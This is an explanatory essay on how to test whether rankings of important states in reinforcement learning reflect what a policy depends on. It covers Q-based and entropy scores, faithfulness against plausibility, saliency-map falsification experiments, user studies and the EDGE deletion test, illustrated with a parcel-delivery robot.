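# How to Test Whether a Ranking of Important States Reflects What a Policy Depends On

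## What does it mean for a policy to depend on a state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. Training usually produces a neural network that acts well, but no explanation of its decisions. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to provide one. One of their tools is the state ranking, a list of states or time steps ordered by how much the agent's decision at each supposedly matters. The entries at the top are called the highlighted states. Someone deciding whether to trust a robot can study ten highlighted states instead of watching the robot for a week.

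A ranking of important states can look right without reflecting what the agent's policy depends on. Testing it first requires a definition of "matters", a word the literature uses in more than one sense.

### The basic terms, and a robot to try them on

Suppose a robot carries a parcel across a building in ten steps. At each step it is in a *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and nearby obstacles. The robot then takes an *action*. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing actions, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

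The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Most training methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The robot earns 1 if it delivers the parcel and 0 otherwise. We ignore discounting for now ($\gamma = 1$), so its expected return is its probability of delivering the parcel.

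The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much higher or lower the expected return is when the agent takes action $a$ first instead of following its policy from the start.

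In the building example, the trained robot succeeds in 90% of its runs. It fails only between steps 8 and 10, where the floor is slippery and it has a 10% chance of falling whatever it does. At step 4 it has two actions, one of which sends it down a stairwell and ends the delivery. At step 8 it has three actions, one of which also ends the delivery. At every other step, the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. The policy never takes either of the actions that end the delivery.

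So $V$ is 0.9 at every step up to the slippery stretch. At step 4 the safe action has a $Q$ of 0.9 and an advantage of 0, and the fatal action has a $Q$ of 0 and an advantage of −0.9. If an experimenter replaces the policy's action at step 4 with a random one, half the runs end in the stairwell and success falls to ½ × 90% = 45%. A random action at step 8 lowers success to ⅔ × 90% = 60%, and random actions at steps 4 and 8 together lower it to ½ × ⅔ × 90% = 30%. A random action at step 10 doesn't affect the success rate.

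### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things an explanation of an agent might be about: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work in their line of research often conflated these. Their method divides credit among the features of a single state (the separate numbers that describe it) and does not rank states, but the distinction also applies to rankings of states.

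A claim about behaviour at a highlighted state is that the policy would choose a different action there if the agent observed something different. A claim about outcomes is that taking a different action there would change the return. A claim about predictions is that learning that the agent has reached the state changes an observer's estimate of the return.

A driving example from the same paper shows that a sign can affect a car's behaviour without affecting the outcome. The car follows road signs to its destination, and the sign at the first junction points right. If the sign pointed left, the car would go left, so its behaviour depends on the sign. But both roads are equally long, so the expected return from the junction is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, so the expected return is 9 if the car can read the sign and 4 if it has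 to guess.

Outcome and prediction are easier to confuse, since both concern expected return. Beechey and colleagues show the difference with a game of noughts and crosses in which both sides play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is zero in every position. In the position they examine, the agent loses unless it blocks the bottom-centre square. Their method gives the opponent's two marks the most credit for the outcome, because those marks make the agent block. It gives every square zero credit for the prediction, because the predicted return is zero whatever the squares contain.

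The robot's run has the same structure. Its chance of success is 90% both before and after step 4, because the policy always gets that step right, and the same holds for step 8. The forecast therefore stays flat through both of the decisions on which the delivery depends. It rises only in the last stretch, from 90% to 100% if the robot has stayed upright. At step 10, when the robot arrives, any action would still deliver the parcel, so a ranking that puts this step first is wrong about what affects the outcome. The ranking can look sensible because the goal is in view, the reward is about to come, and the forecast has just reached its peak, and it is defensible as a claim about predictions.

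People who look at "important states" usually want the claim about outcomes, because they want to know where the agent's success depends on choosing well. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) makes that claim testable. It defines a modified policy that acts differently in one state and follows the original policy everywhere else, and measures the expected return under it. Any change in return then comes from what the agent does in that state.

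### States, time steps and pixels

Rankings also differ in what they rank. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. Eight of the works summarise a whole policy by its critical states, and only four pick out the important elements of a single episode. Another 32 use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of one image that most affected the agent's choice of action. A saliency map of the robot's camera picture at step 4 might highlight the stairwell. This shows what the robot responds to at that moment, but it doesn't show whether step 4 matters more than step 7.

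How important a state is can also depend on whether we consider one episode or all episodes. Every run of the robot passes through steps 4 and 8, so here the two kinds of ranking agree. But suppose there were also a side corridor that the robot entered once in a hundred runs, where one of the available actions was fatal. In an episode that goes through the corridor, the decision there matters as much as any other. Averaged over all episodes, a random action there lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point. Both assessments are correct, but readers have to guess which one a ranking reflects if its scope is not specified.

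### How methods score a state

The oldest common score is the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

*Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) calls this the classic view of importance. For the robot, it gives 0.9 at both step 4 and step 8 because it measures how bad the worst action is, not how many actions are bad.

Replacing the worst action with the average one breaks the tie. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one where acting at random turns out much worse than acting optimally, that is, where

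$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \operatorname{mean}_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t$$

Here the mean counts every available action equally, and the user chooses the threshold $t$. Their example is a car on a highway. Whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side hardly matters when no other vehicles are near, but its choice of action matters a great deal when the vehicle directly in front slams on its brakes. For the robot, the score is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 at step 4 and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 at step 8.

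Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, reached a more general version from another direction. They let an agent hand any decision to a default policy and charge it a fixed penalty whenever it decides for itself. The best strategy is then to take control only where the *lazy gap* exceeds the penalty:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}[Q(s,a)]$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the default policy, and the second term is the average $Q$ when the default chooses the action. If the default is uniformly random, the formula is the same as that of Huang and colleagues. Importance in this sense is always relative to the default, so the important states can be quite different with another default. In one experiment by Jacq and colleagues, an agent crosses three rivers by narrow bridges. The default policy acts perfectly on land and randomly on the bridges, so the lazy gap is zero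 everywhere except on the bridges.

The robot example also shows this. If the policy already takes the best action, the gap between best and average $Q$ equals the success lost by taking a random action at that step, and the gap between best and worst equals the loss from the most damaging action. A third variant, best minus second-best, gives the loss from the least damaging change. It is zero at step 8, where the robot has two safe actions.

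| | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 10 and all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst $Q$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Best minus average $Q$ | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Best minus second-best $Q$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Success after a random action there | 45% | 60% | 90% |

Jacq and colleagues compared the three measures in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy gap singled out the key, the doorways and the treasure. Best minus second-best spread importance evenly along the whole optimal path. Best minus worst mostly reflected how close a state was to the reward.

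Discounting probably explains that last result, and it can distort the other scores too. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 for the robot, every $Q$ shrinks more at step 4 than at step 8, because arrival is six steps away from step 4 and only two from step 8. The best-worst gap is now 0.48 at step 4 and 0.73 at step 8. The best-average gap also changes order, but only slightly, with 0.239 at step 4 and 0.243 at step 8. The building and the robot have not changed, and a random action at step 4 still lowers the success rate more than one at step 8. A discount factor closer to 1, such as 0.99, keeps the original order.

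The entropy of the policy's action distribution provides a score that needs no $Q$ at all:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when it chooses evenly among all of them. Huang and colleagues treat a state as critical if the policy's entropy there falls below a threshold. On its face this measures behaviour, since it records how definite the policy's choice is, not what follows from it. Low entropy picks out the states where the choice matters only if the policy is definite in those states and random elsewhere. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, and Huang and colleagues warn that it can produce nearly deterministic policies for which every state looks critical. A robot that always turns left at step 2 out of habit has the same entropy there as at step 4.

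Their remedy is maximum-entropy training, which rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can without giving up too much reward. Even then, they found the $Q$-based score more reliable, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy without making its behaviour more varied. Entropy also depends on the number of available actions. A maximum-entropy robot would choose evenly between the two safe actions at step 8, giving an entropy of one bit, the same as at a harmless step with only two actions. Dividing by the largest possible entropy, the logarithm of the number of actions, fixes this particular problem.

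F and colleagues use that normalised entropy as one of several multipliers for the best-worst gap. They object that the plain gap ignores how decisively the policy favours one action over other good ones. The multiplier that worked best for them was closeness to the goal, as estimated by $V$. In a simulated moon landing, the five trajectories ranked highest with this multiplier earned an average reward of 207, compared with 117 for the five ranked highest by the plain gap. Closeness to the goal helps to pick good trajectories out of a mixed collection, which was their aim, but it is a poor guide to which decisions matter because it ranks late states higher. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the robot's step 8 already scores about 1.5 times as high as step 4 on the plain gap, and multiplying by $V$ raises that ratio to 2.3.

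Other methods learn the score from data. EDGE, a method from 2021, trains a model to predict an episode's final reward and uses that model to identify the important time steps. StateMask trains a second network to find the steps at which random actions do little harm. A method that learns from predictions can miss decisive steps. In recordings of the robot's normal runs, steps 4 and 8 look the same whether the delivery later succeeds or fails, because the policy never errs there. Only the last stretch differs between successes and failures, so a model could predict the result perfectly from those recordings while ignoring steps 4 and 8, even though both are decisive.

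The $Q$-based scores are safer in principle, since a correct $Q$ gives the expected return of every action in a state, including those the agent didn't take. In practice, another neural network usually estimates $Q$, and it is trained mostly on actions the agent did take. Its estimate for the stairwell may rest on a few early accidents. A ranking computed from these estimates is a hypothesis about outcomes, and it can be wrong wherever the estimates are wrong.

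### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish two properties of an explanation that many papers had treated as one. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reaches its decisions. A state ranking is faithful if the states it highlights are the ones the policy depends on. Many papers call faithfulness "fidelity".

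Plausibility and faithfulness can vary independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in a text when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though nothing highlighted affected the model's answers. They conclude that people's judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, and that an explanation isn't shown to be faithful by helping users perform better. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful by looking at it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

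For a user study, Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies, one for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. Each of 60 participants saw either ten critical states per policy, ten randomly chosen states, or a minute of ordinary driving. Those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take the wheel from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no such difference. This is good evidence that seeing critical states helps people calibrate their trust. It does not establish that either policy's driving depended on those states, because nobody changed the policy's actions there to see what would happen.

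The same study shows why an odd-looking ranking can still be a good one. The researchers disagreed that two of the less-trained policy's critical states were critical, and they took this as a warning about the policy. If a policy has learned something foolish, a faithful ranking should look odd, and a method that removed those states would please its users but hide the defect.

Recent work on image classifiers supports this separation. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained classifiers so that their explanations would point at the object and away from planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training directly on the explanations raised the share of importance falling on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average once the shortcuts no longer matched the labels. More plausible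 explanations also did not reliably score higher on tests of fidelity. These results are for classifiers, not policies, but there is no apparent reason why choosing actions over time would close the gap.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A state ranking's claims about outcomes are easier to test. They concern what would happen if the agent acted differently, and an experimenter can make it act differently in a simulator and count the successes.

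Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simpler than the model will leave something out. The robot example shows why degrees of faithfulness are useful. A ranking that lists step 8 before step 4 has them in the wrong order, because a random action does more damage at step 4, but it still includes both decisions the delivery depends on. An engineer using a ranking that starts with step 10 and omits step 4 would inspect a spot where the robot's choices make no difference and miss the stairwell.

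## Why is a convincing explanation not evidence that it is right?

A ranking that puts step 10 first and omits the stairwell is wrong, but someone could easily defend it by saying that step 10 matters most because the robot is about to arrive. People can invent a similar explanation for almost any set of highlights. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) was the first systematic attempt to test such explanations in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a many-layered neural network. The paper studied saliency maps rather than state rankings, but much of what it found applies to both.

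### The stories researchers told

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found that 11 of them contained a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaves. Every claim relied on reading the highlighted area as the thing the agent was focusing on. Forty of the 46 (87%) also included a story about what the policy had learned. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

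In a racing game, the highlights moved from the other cars to the mileage board when the agent had almost reached its target, and the researchers wrote that it "celebrates in advance". In a submarine game, another group reported that the agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what could show the second claim to be false. An agent that shoots at divers might be confusing them with enemies, but it might also shoot at anything that comes close, and the highlights could look the same either way.

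One of the three exceptions shows how little effort a test can take. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route through the maze, so they put an extra pellet right next to that route. The agent went past without eating it.

### Three stories put to the test

To make such stories testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a fixed pattern:

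$$\{X\} \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{B\}$$

$X$ is something visible in the game, $R$ is what the network supposedly computes from it, and $B$ is what the agent does over many frames. Separating them shows that $X$ and $B$ are observations and $R$ is a guess. An experimenter can test the guess by moving or altering $X$. The network doesn't change after training, so if it has learned to recognise $X$, the highlights should follow $X$.

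They tried this on agents they had trained to play two Atari games, using versions of the games that let them change the bricks, the enemies or the score. They changed the game itself instead of painting over pixels so that the resulting image was still one that could appear in the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball get behind it and destroy many bricks at once, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim for the tunnel. Saliency maps seemed to support this claim because they highlighted the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues then slid the whole wall sideways, with the tunnel intact. The highlight faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the pattern. The highlight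 depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so the presence of a tunnel could not explain it alone.

This refutes the general explanation, but not every version of it. The experiment measured the highlights in the maps, not what the agent was aiming at. An agent that aims at tunnels only on the right side of the screen might produce the same maps.

The second game, Amidar, is a maze game in which the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. The score display was surprisingly salient, often as much as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, one possible explanation was that the agent used the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was. Atrey and colleagues falsified the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, filled it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changed the agent's reward over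 the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. The step-by-step correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.041 to 0.274, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because even a weak correlation can be significant with 1,000 time steps, and a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

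Tampering with the score did affect the agent, so the map was right to highlight it. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or heading for an early death, so nobody could have told from it how the policy used the score.

Measurements did not support the last explanation, which also came from watching Amidar. Enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, only one of the five enemies showed the expected link (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency), and another showed a weak link in the opposite direction. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer to the player or further away, the effect on saliency was indistinguishable from zero for all five.

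Another saliency method blurs small regions of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. With this method, all five enemies were more salient when they were near, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation persisted for only one of them, and it was weak (−0.126). The samples for the other four were smaller, so the test could have missed a weak effect. Still, a careful viewer who correctly saw that near enemies were brighter in these maps would probably have been wrong to conclude that nearness was the cause.

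### The same pattern for state rankings

A state ranking implies only that the policy's choice matters more in some states than in others. This is a narrower claim than most explanations drawn from saliency maps, which often involve features such as tunnels or enemies, or a theory of what the network represents.

People read more into a ranking than it shows. Someone who sees that a ranking for Pong puts the frames with an approaching ball at the top may conclude that the agent knows when to concentrate. Rankings can also be confounded. In Breakout the highlights varied with location, and within an episode the obvious confounder is time. Late states are close to the reward and often look dramatic, so a method that simply favoured late states would produce many convincing highlights.

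The pattern of Atrey and colleagues can be adapted to rankings. If states $X$ rank highest, the outcome should depend on the policy's choices in $X$, and replacing those choices should lower the return more than replacing choices elsewhere. For the robot, a ranking that puts step 4 first would pass this test, while one that puts step 10 first would fail it.

### Agreement with intuition

Researchers often support a ranking in a different way, by showing that people agree with it. In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran such a user study with 41 people recruited by convenience sampling (whoever was easy to reach). A fifth had never heard of explainable reinforcement learning, about half knew something about it, and 29% were experts or had published in the field.

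The participants watched videos of two simulated robots in a penalty shootout, with the critical moments marked according to StateMask and three competing methods. They then chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. When the agent was near-optimal, 71% chose StateMask, and when it was sub-optimal, 59% did. Random choice would have given each method about 25%, so the preference is real. Cheng and colleagues concluded that StateMask helps users understand an agent's policy better than the other methods do.

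The study supports the more modest conclusion that StateMask's highlights match what these 41 people think matters in a penalty shootout better than its competitors' do. The participants did not have to predict what the robot would do next, find a fault in it, or answer any other question with a right answer. They also could not check the highlights, because a video shows only what happened when the kicker followed its policy, and whether a moment was critical depends on what would have happened if the kicker had acted differently.

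The same reasoning appears in the paper's examples. In Pong, StateMask gives the most weight to frames in which the ball is flying towards the agent's paddle, and Cheng and colleagues note that this matches human intuition. In the board game Connect 4, it highlights the agent's first move, and they cite an analysis showing that starting in the centre column is usually an advantage. That analysis is about the game in general and is little evidence about this policy, which might beat this opponent from any starting column.

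Cheng and colleagues supported StateMask's claim to be faithful with a test separate from the user study. They made agents act randomly at the highlighted steps and measured the change in reward. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, three of the same researchers (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) later listed StateMask's questionnaire under qualitative evaluation and put tests that alter an agent's actions under fidelity.

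### Why intuition fails worst on a flawed policy

Agreement with intuition might still seem to count for something. How much it counts depends on how often faithful and unfaithful rankings achieve it:

$$\frac{P(\text{matches intuition} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{matches intuition} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

If this ratio is 1, a match provides no evidence. For a competent policy, the ratio is probably not far above 1. A faithful ranking will usually look sensible, because the moments that matter in the game are mostly the moments that matter to the policy. But an unfaithful ranking will often look sensible too, because a method can pick out dramatic moments without reflecting anything about the policy. A match is even weaker evidence because researchers are more likely to abandon a method that produces silly-looking highlights than one that produces plausible but wrong ones.

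Suppose that, for a good policy, 90% of faithful rankings and 80% of unfaithful ones match intuition. Someone who gives a ranking a 50% chance of being faithful should raise that to 53% if it matches. Now suppose the policy has a strange defect, so that only 30% of faithful rankings match intuition, while 80% of unfaithful ones still do. A match should then lower the probability from 50% to 27%. These numbers are invented, but a match is evidence against a ranking whenever faithful rankings of a flawed policy are less likely to match intuition than unfaithful ones.

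A second robot in the same building shows how this can happen. At step 2 both robots can turn left or right, and the two corridors meet again before the stairwell. The original robot can handle either corridor. The second robot has only practised turning left, and in the right-hand corridor it drives in circles until time runs out. It always turns left, so it also succeeds in 90% of its runs, and a video of it looks identical to one of the first robot. But a random action at step 2 sends half its runs into the right-hand corridor and lowers its success rate to 45%, as much as a random action at the stairwell does.

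A faithful ranking for the second robot therefore has steps 2 and 4 tied at the top. Anyone with a floor plan would object to step 2, since both corridors lead to the same place. Most people would probably vote for a ranking with only steps 4 and 8. They would be right about the first robot, but for the second they would be rejecting the only ranking that reveals the defect, and an engineer who followed their advice would never look at step 2.

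*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, also warns that a convincing explanation can hide what actually influenced the answer.

StateMask's user study is only weak evidence on this point. The drop from 71% to 59% fits the argument, but it amounts to about five people. The paper's examples of sub-optimal agents also fail in easily recognisable ways. In Pong, for instance, the paddle overshoots the ball, and a viewer would have picked that moment anyway.

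*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to name each agent's goal. When people saw saliency maps of the agent trained to lose a life, they most often said its goal was to eat dots. When they saw a description of the agent's next action, they answered "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 cases, although the agent had one of those goals in only 200. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something reasonable.

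Their results include an exception. When people saw another kind of explanation, which showed the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps, they recognised the self-destructive agent about half the time, twice the rate of guessing. They could recognise it because only that agent expected negative rewards. People can identify a perverse policy if the explanation includes something that a sensible policy would not produce.

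### What user studies can measure

User studies are still useful because explanations are for people, and even a perfectly faithful ranking is no use if nobody can learn from it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the field overwhelmingly measures fidelity and performance and neglects the people who are supposed to use the explanations. When researchers do involve people, they tend to ask for their opinions.

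Gyevnar and Towers recommend asking people questions that have right answers, such as what the agent will do next, which goal on a list it has, and what would have to change for it to act differently. They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or from general knowledge. They would still collect opinions, because a user who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than one who has seen no explanation.

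In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) describe highlights that people struggled to use. They built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in a certain lane and above another car on the screen, and then began trying to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight could search for clips by describing a situation, and five received clips ranked by the importance of their states. Three of the five had the right hypothesis at some point but dropped it for a vaguer one. They complained that the clips tended to show the moments near a crash without the events leading up to it.

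The sample is tiny, but the complaint points to a real limitation. The car's choices may well have mattered most just before a crash, as the ranking indicated. But the students needed to know what set off the dangerous behaviour, which a list of high-stakes moments doesn't necessarily include.

Predicting behaviour is also a limited test of an explanation. Researchers call an explanation *simulatable* if people can use it to predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or an AI judge does the predicting. For a state ranking, the two are less closely tied. Both robots turn left at step 2, but turning right would ruin the delivery for only one of them, so someone who correctly predicts the left turn still doesn't know whether it matters.

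### Persuasion and accuracy measured together

Some recent studies have measured both how convincing people find an explanation and how well they perform when using it. In *ReShap* (2026), people work out an agent's next action in one task and rate how much they trust it in another. The Ms. Pac-Man study is especially informative because its participants also reported their confidence in each answer and rated how well they understood each kind of explanation. Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

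| Explanation shown | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right about half as often with the description. The forecast of expected rewards came second for accuracy but last for self-rated understanding, so a researcher who collected only the ratings would have underrated it. Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might have raised the accuracy. Also, none of the four explanations is a state ranking.

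An explanation doesn't need content to satisfy people. For *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits in a series of invented cases. During practice, one group received useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received "placebic" explanations, which didn't say why an age was best, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A third group received none. In the test that followed, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given useful explanations, 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group given none.

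The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The study could not establish whether the groups differed in how helpful they found the explanations. People given useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than people given none, but their average error was not significantly lower. The placebic explanations were also true, so the study shows that people can be content with an empty explanation, but it did not test whether they would be content with a false one.

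In other studies, satisfaction and accuracy rose together. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that people with explanations correctly identified the cause of an agent's problem in 65% of answers, compared with 27% for people without them, and were also more satisfied. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which concerns teams of agents, the explanations that helped people predict behaviour also received higher ratings than a simpler alternative. So people don't systematically prefer bad explanations. But the relationship between satisfaction and accuracy varies across studies, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the two rose together in a given case.

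Paying people to be accurate doesn't stop convincing explanations from misleading them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people earned a bonus for each correct judgement of a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Explanations that gave only points in favour of an answer persuaded many of them to accept wrong ones. Misplaced trust was least common when people saw points for and against. A list of highlighted states is similarly one-sided, because it shows the moments that supposedly matter but not what happens when the agent acts differently there, or whether acting differently elsewhere would have done as much damage.

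## What happens when the policy is overridden at the highlighted states?

Anyone with a simulator can override the policy's actions at the highlighted states and measure how much the outcome changes. This is a deletion test, because it deletes the policy's decisions from part of an episode. If the ranking correctly identifies the states that matter to the outcome, the change should be large, though deciding what counts as large is harder than running the test.

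### The EDGE test, step by step

The version that later researchers have reused comes from *EDGE* (2021), by Guo, Wu and colleagues, who needed a way to evaluate their own ranking method. It works as follows:

1. Take a recorded episode and the $K$ time steps that the ranking puts highest.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of consecutive steps among those $K$.
3. Start the episode again and replay the recorded actions up to the beginning of that run.
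4. Take random actions until the end of the run.
5. Return control to the policy and let it finish the episode.
6. Compare the final reward with the one in the recording.

Suppose a ranking of the delivery robot's ten steps puts steps 3, 4, 5 and 9 at the top. The longest consecutive stretch is steps 3 to 5, so the experimenter replays the robot's first two actions, makes it act randomly for the next three steps, and lets the policy take over at step 6 unless the robot is already at the bottom of the stairwell. Over many trials, the robot makes the delivery 45% of the time, compared with 90% when the policy is in control throughout.

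### Why the experimenter has to run the episode again

The random actions at steps 3 to 5 have to be tested in a new run. Writing them into the existing recording would be less work, but the steps that follow might no longer be possible. If the new action at step 4 sends the robot down the stairwell, the recording still shows it rolling along the corridor at step 5. Guo and colleagues reject this shortcut because a changed action affects the states and actions that follow it. The recorded reward also comes from the original actions, so only a new run can show what reward the new ones would have produced.

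Replaying the recorded actions leads back to the same situation only if the simulator starts from the same position and repeats the same random events, including anything an opponent does. If the policy has a memory, Guo and colleagues keep feeding it observations while random actions replace its own. Otherwise it would resume control with a gap in its memory, which might cause some of the drop in performance.

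Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, edit recordings to train a network called the Deep State Identifier to pick out important frames. During training, they blank out parts of a video, and a second network predicts the return from what is left. They note that running the agent can't reveal the true return of a video with missing frames, so they rely on the second network to make sensible predictions from incomplete videos. This measures how the predictor responds to the missing frames, and the agent might not depend on the same ones.

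A ranking can explain its reward predictor well but have low fidelity to the agent. A supplement to *EDGE* reports a test in which the researchers kept only the top $K$ steps of each recording and checked whether a reward predictor could still predict the result. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated contest in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, a saliency method did better than EDGE on this test, but EDGE did better when the researchers reran the episodes with random actions. They found the same mismatch in other cases.

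### How the score works

A ranking could easily cause a large change by highlighting most of the episode, so Guo and colleagues adjust for the length of the run. Their original score is lower for better rankings. Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign when they tested StateMask, so that higher is better:

$$F = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the final rewards with and without the random actions, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest difference possible in that game. The length of the overridden run is $l$, and the length of the whole episode is $L$. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which sign each paper uses.

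Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so the score is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of the reward that changed, divided by the share of the episode that the experimenter overrode. Suppose random actions during 10 steps of a 100-step episode shift the reward by half the maximum. The score is

$$\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

If a 2-step run in the same episode shifts the reward by a tenth of the maximum, its score is $\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.02$, which is also $\ln 5$. The two runs get the same score because it measures effect per unit of length, but an engineer who wants to know which decisions can ruin a delivery would care much more about the 10-step run.

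Dividing by length penalises padding. In the robot example, the run from step 3 to step 5 lowers the success rate by 45 points, all because of step 4. With that average drop as $|d|$, the run scores $\ln(0.45/0.3) \approx 0.41$. A ranking that isolated step 4 would score $\ln(0.45/0.1) \approx 1.50$.

The adjustment can also favor short runs too much. In a 200-step episode, a run of 40 steps can score at most $\ln 5$, even if overriding it changes the result every time. A single step gets the same score if overriding it shifts the reward by only 2.5% of the maximum. Rankings that scatter their highlights through the episode usually have short runs, so they get this advantage automatically. In their later survey, Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler comparison, in which researchers override the same number of states for every method and see which causes the largest change in performance,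 so they don't have to decide how much each step should count.

### What the score leaves out

The longest run may omit the most important highlight. If a ranking has the robot's steps 4, 8, 9 and 10 at the top, the experimenter overrides steps 8 to 10 and the success rate falls to 60%. Step 4 is not tested, although a random action there does more damage than at any other step. A ranking with the harmless step 2 in place of step 4 would get the same score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that testing several separate runs would be better.

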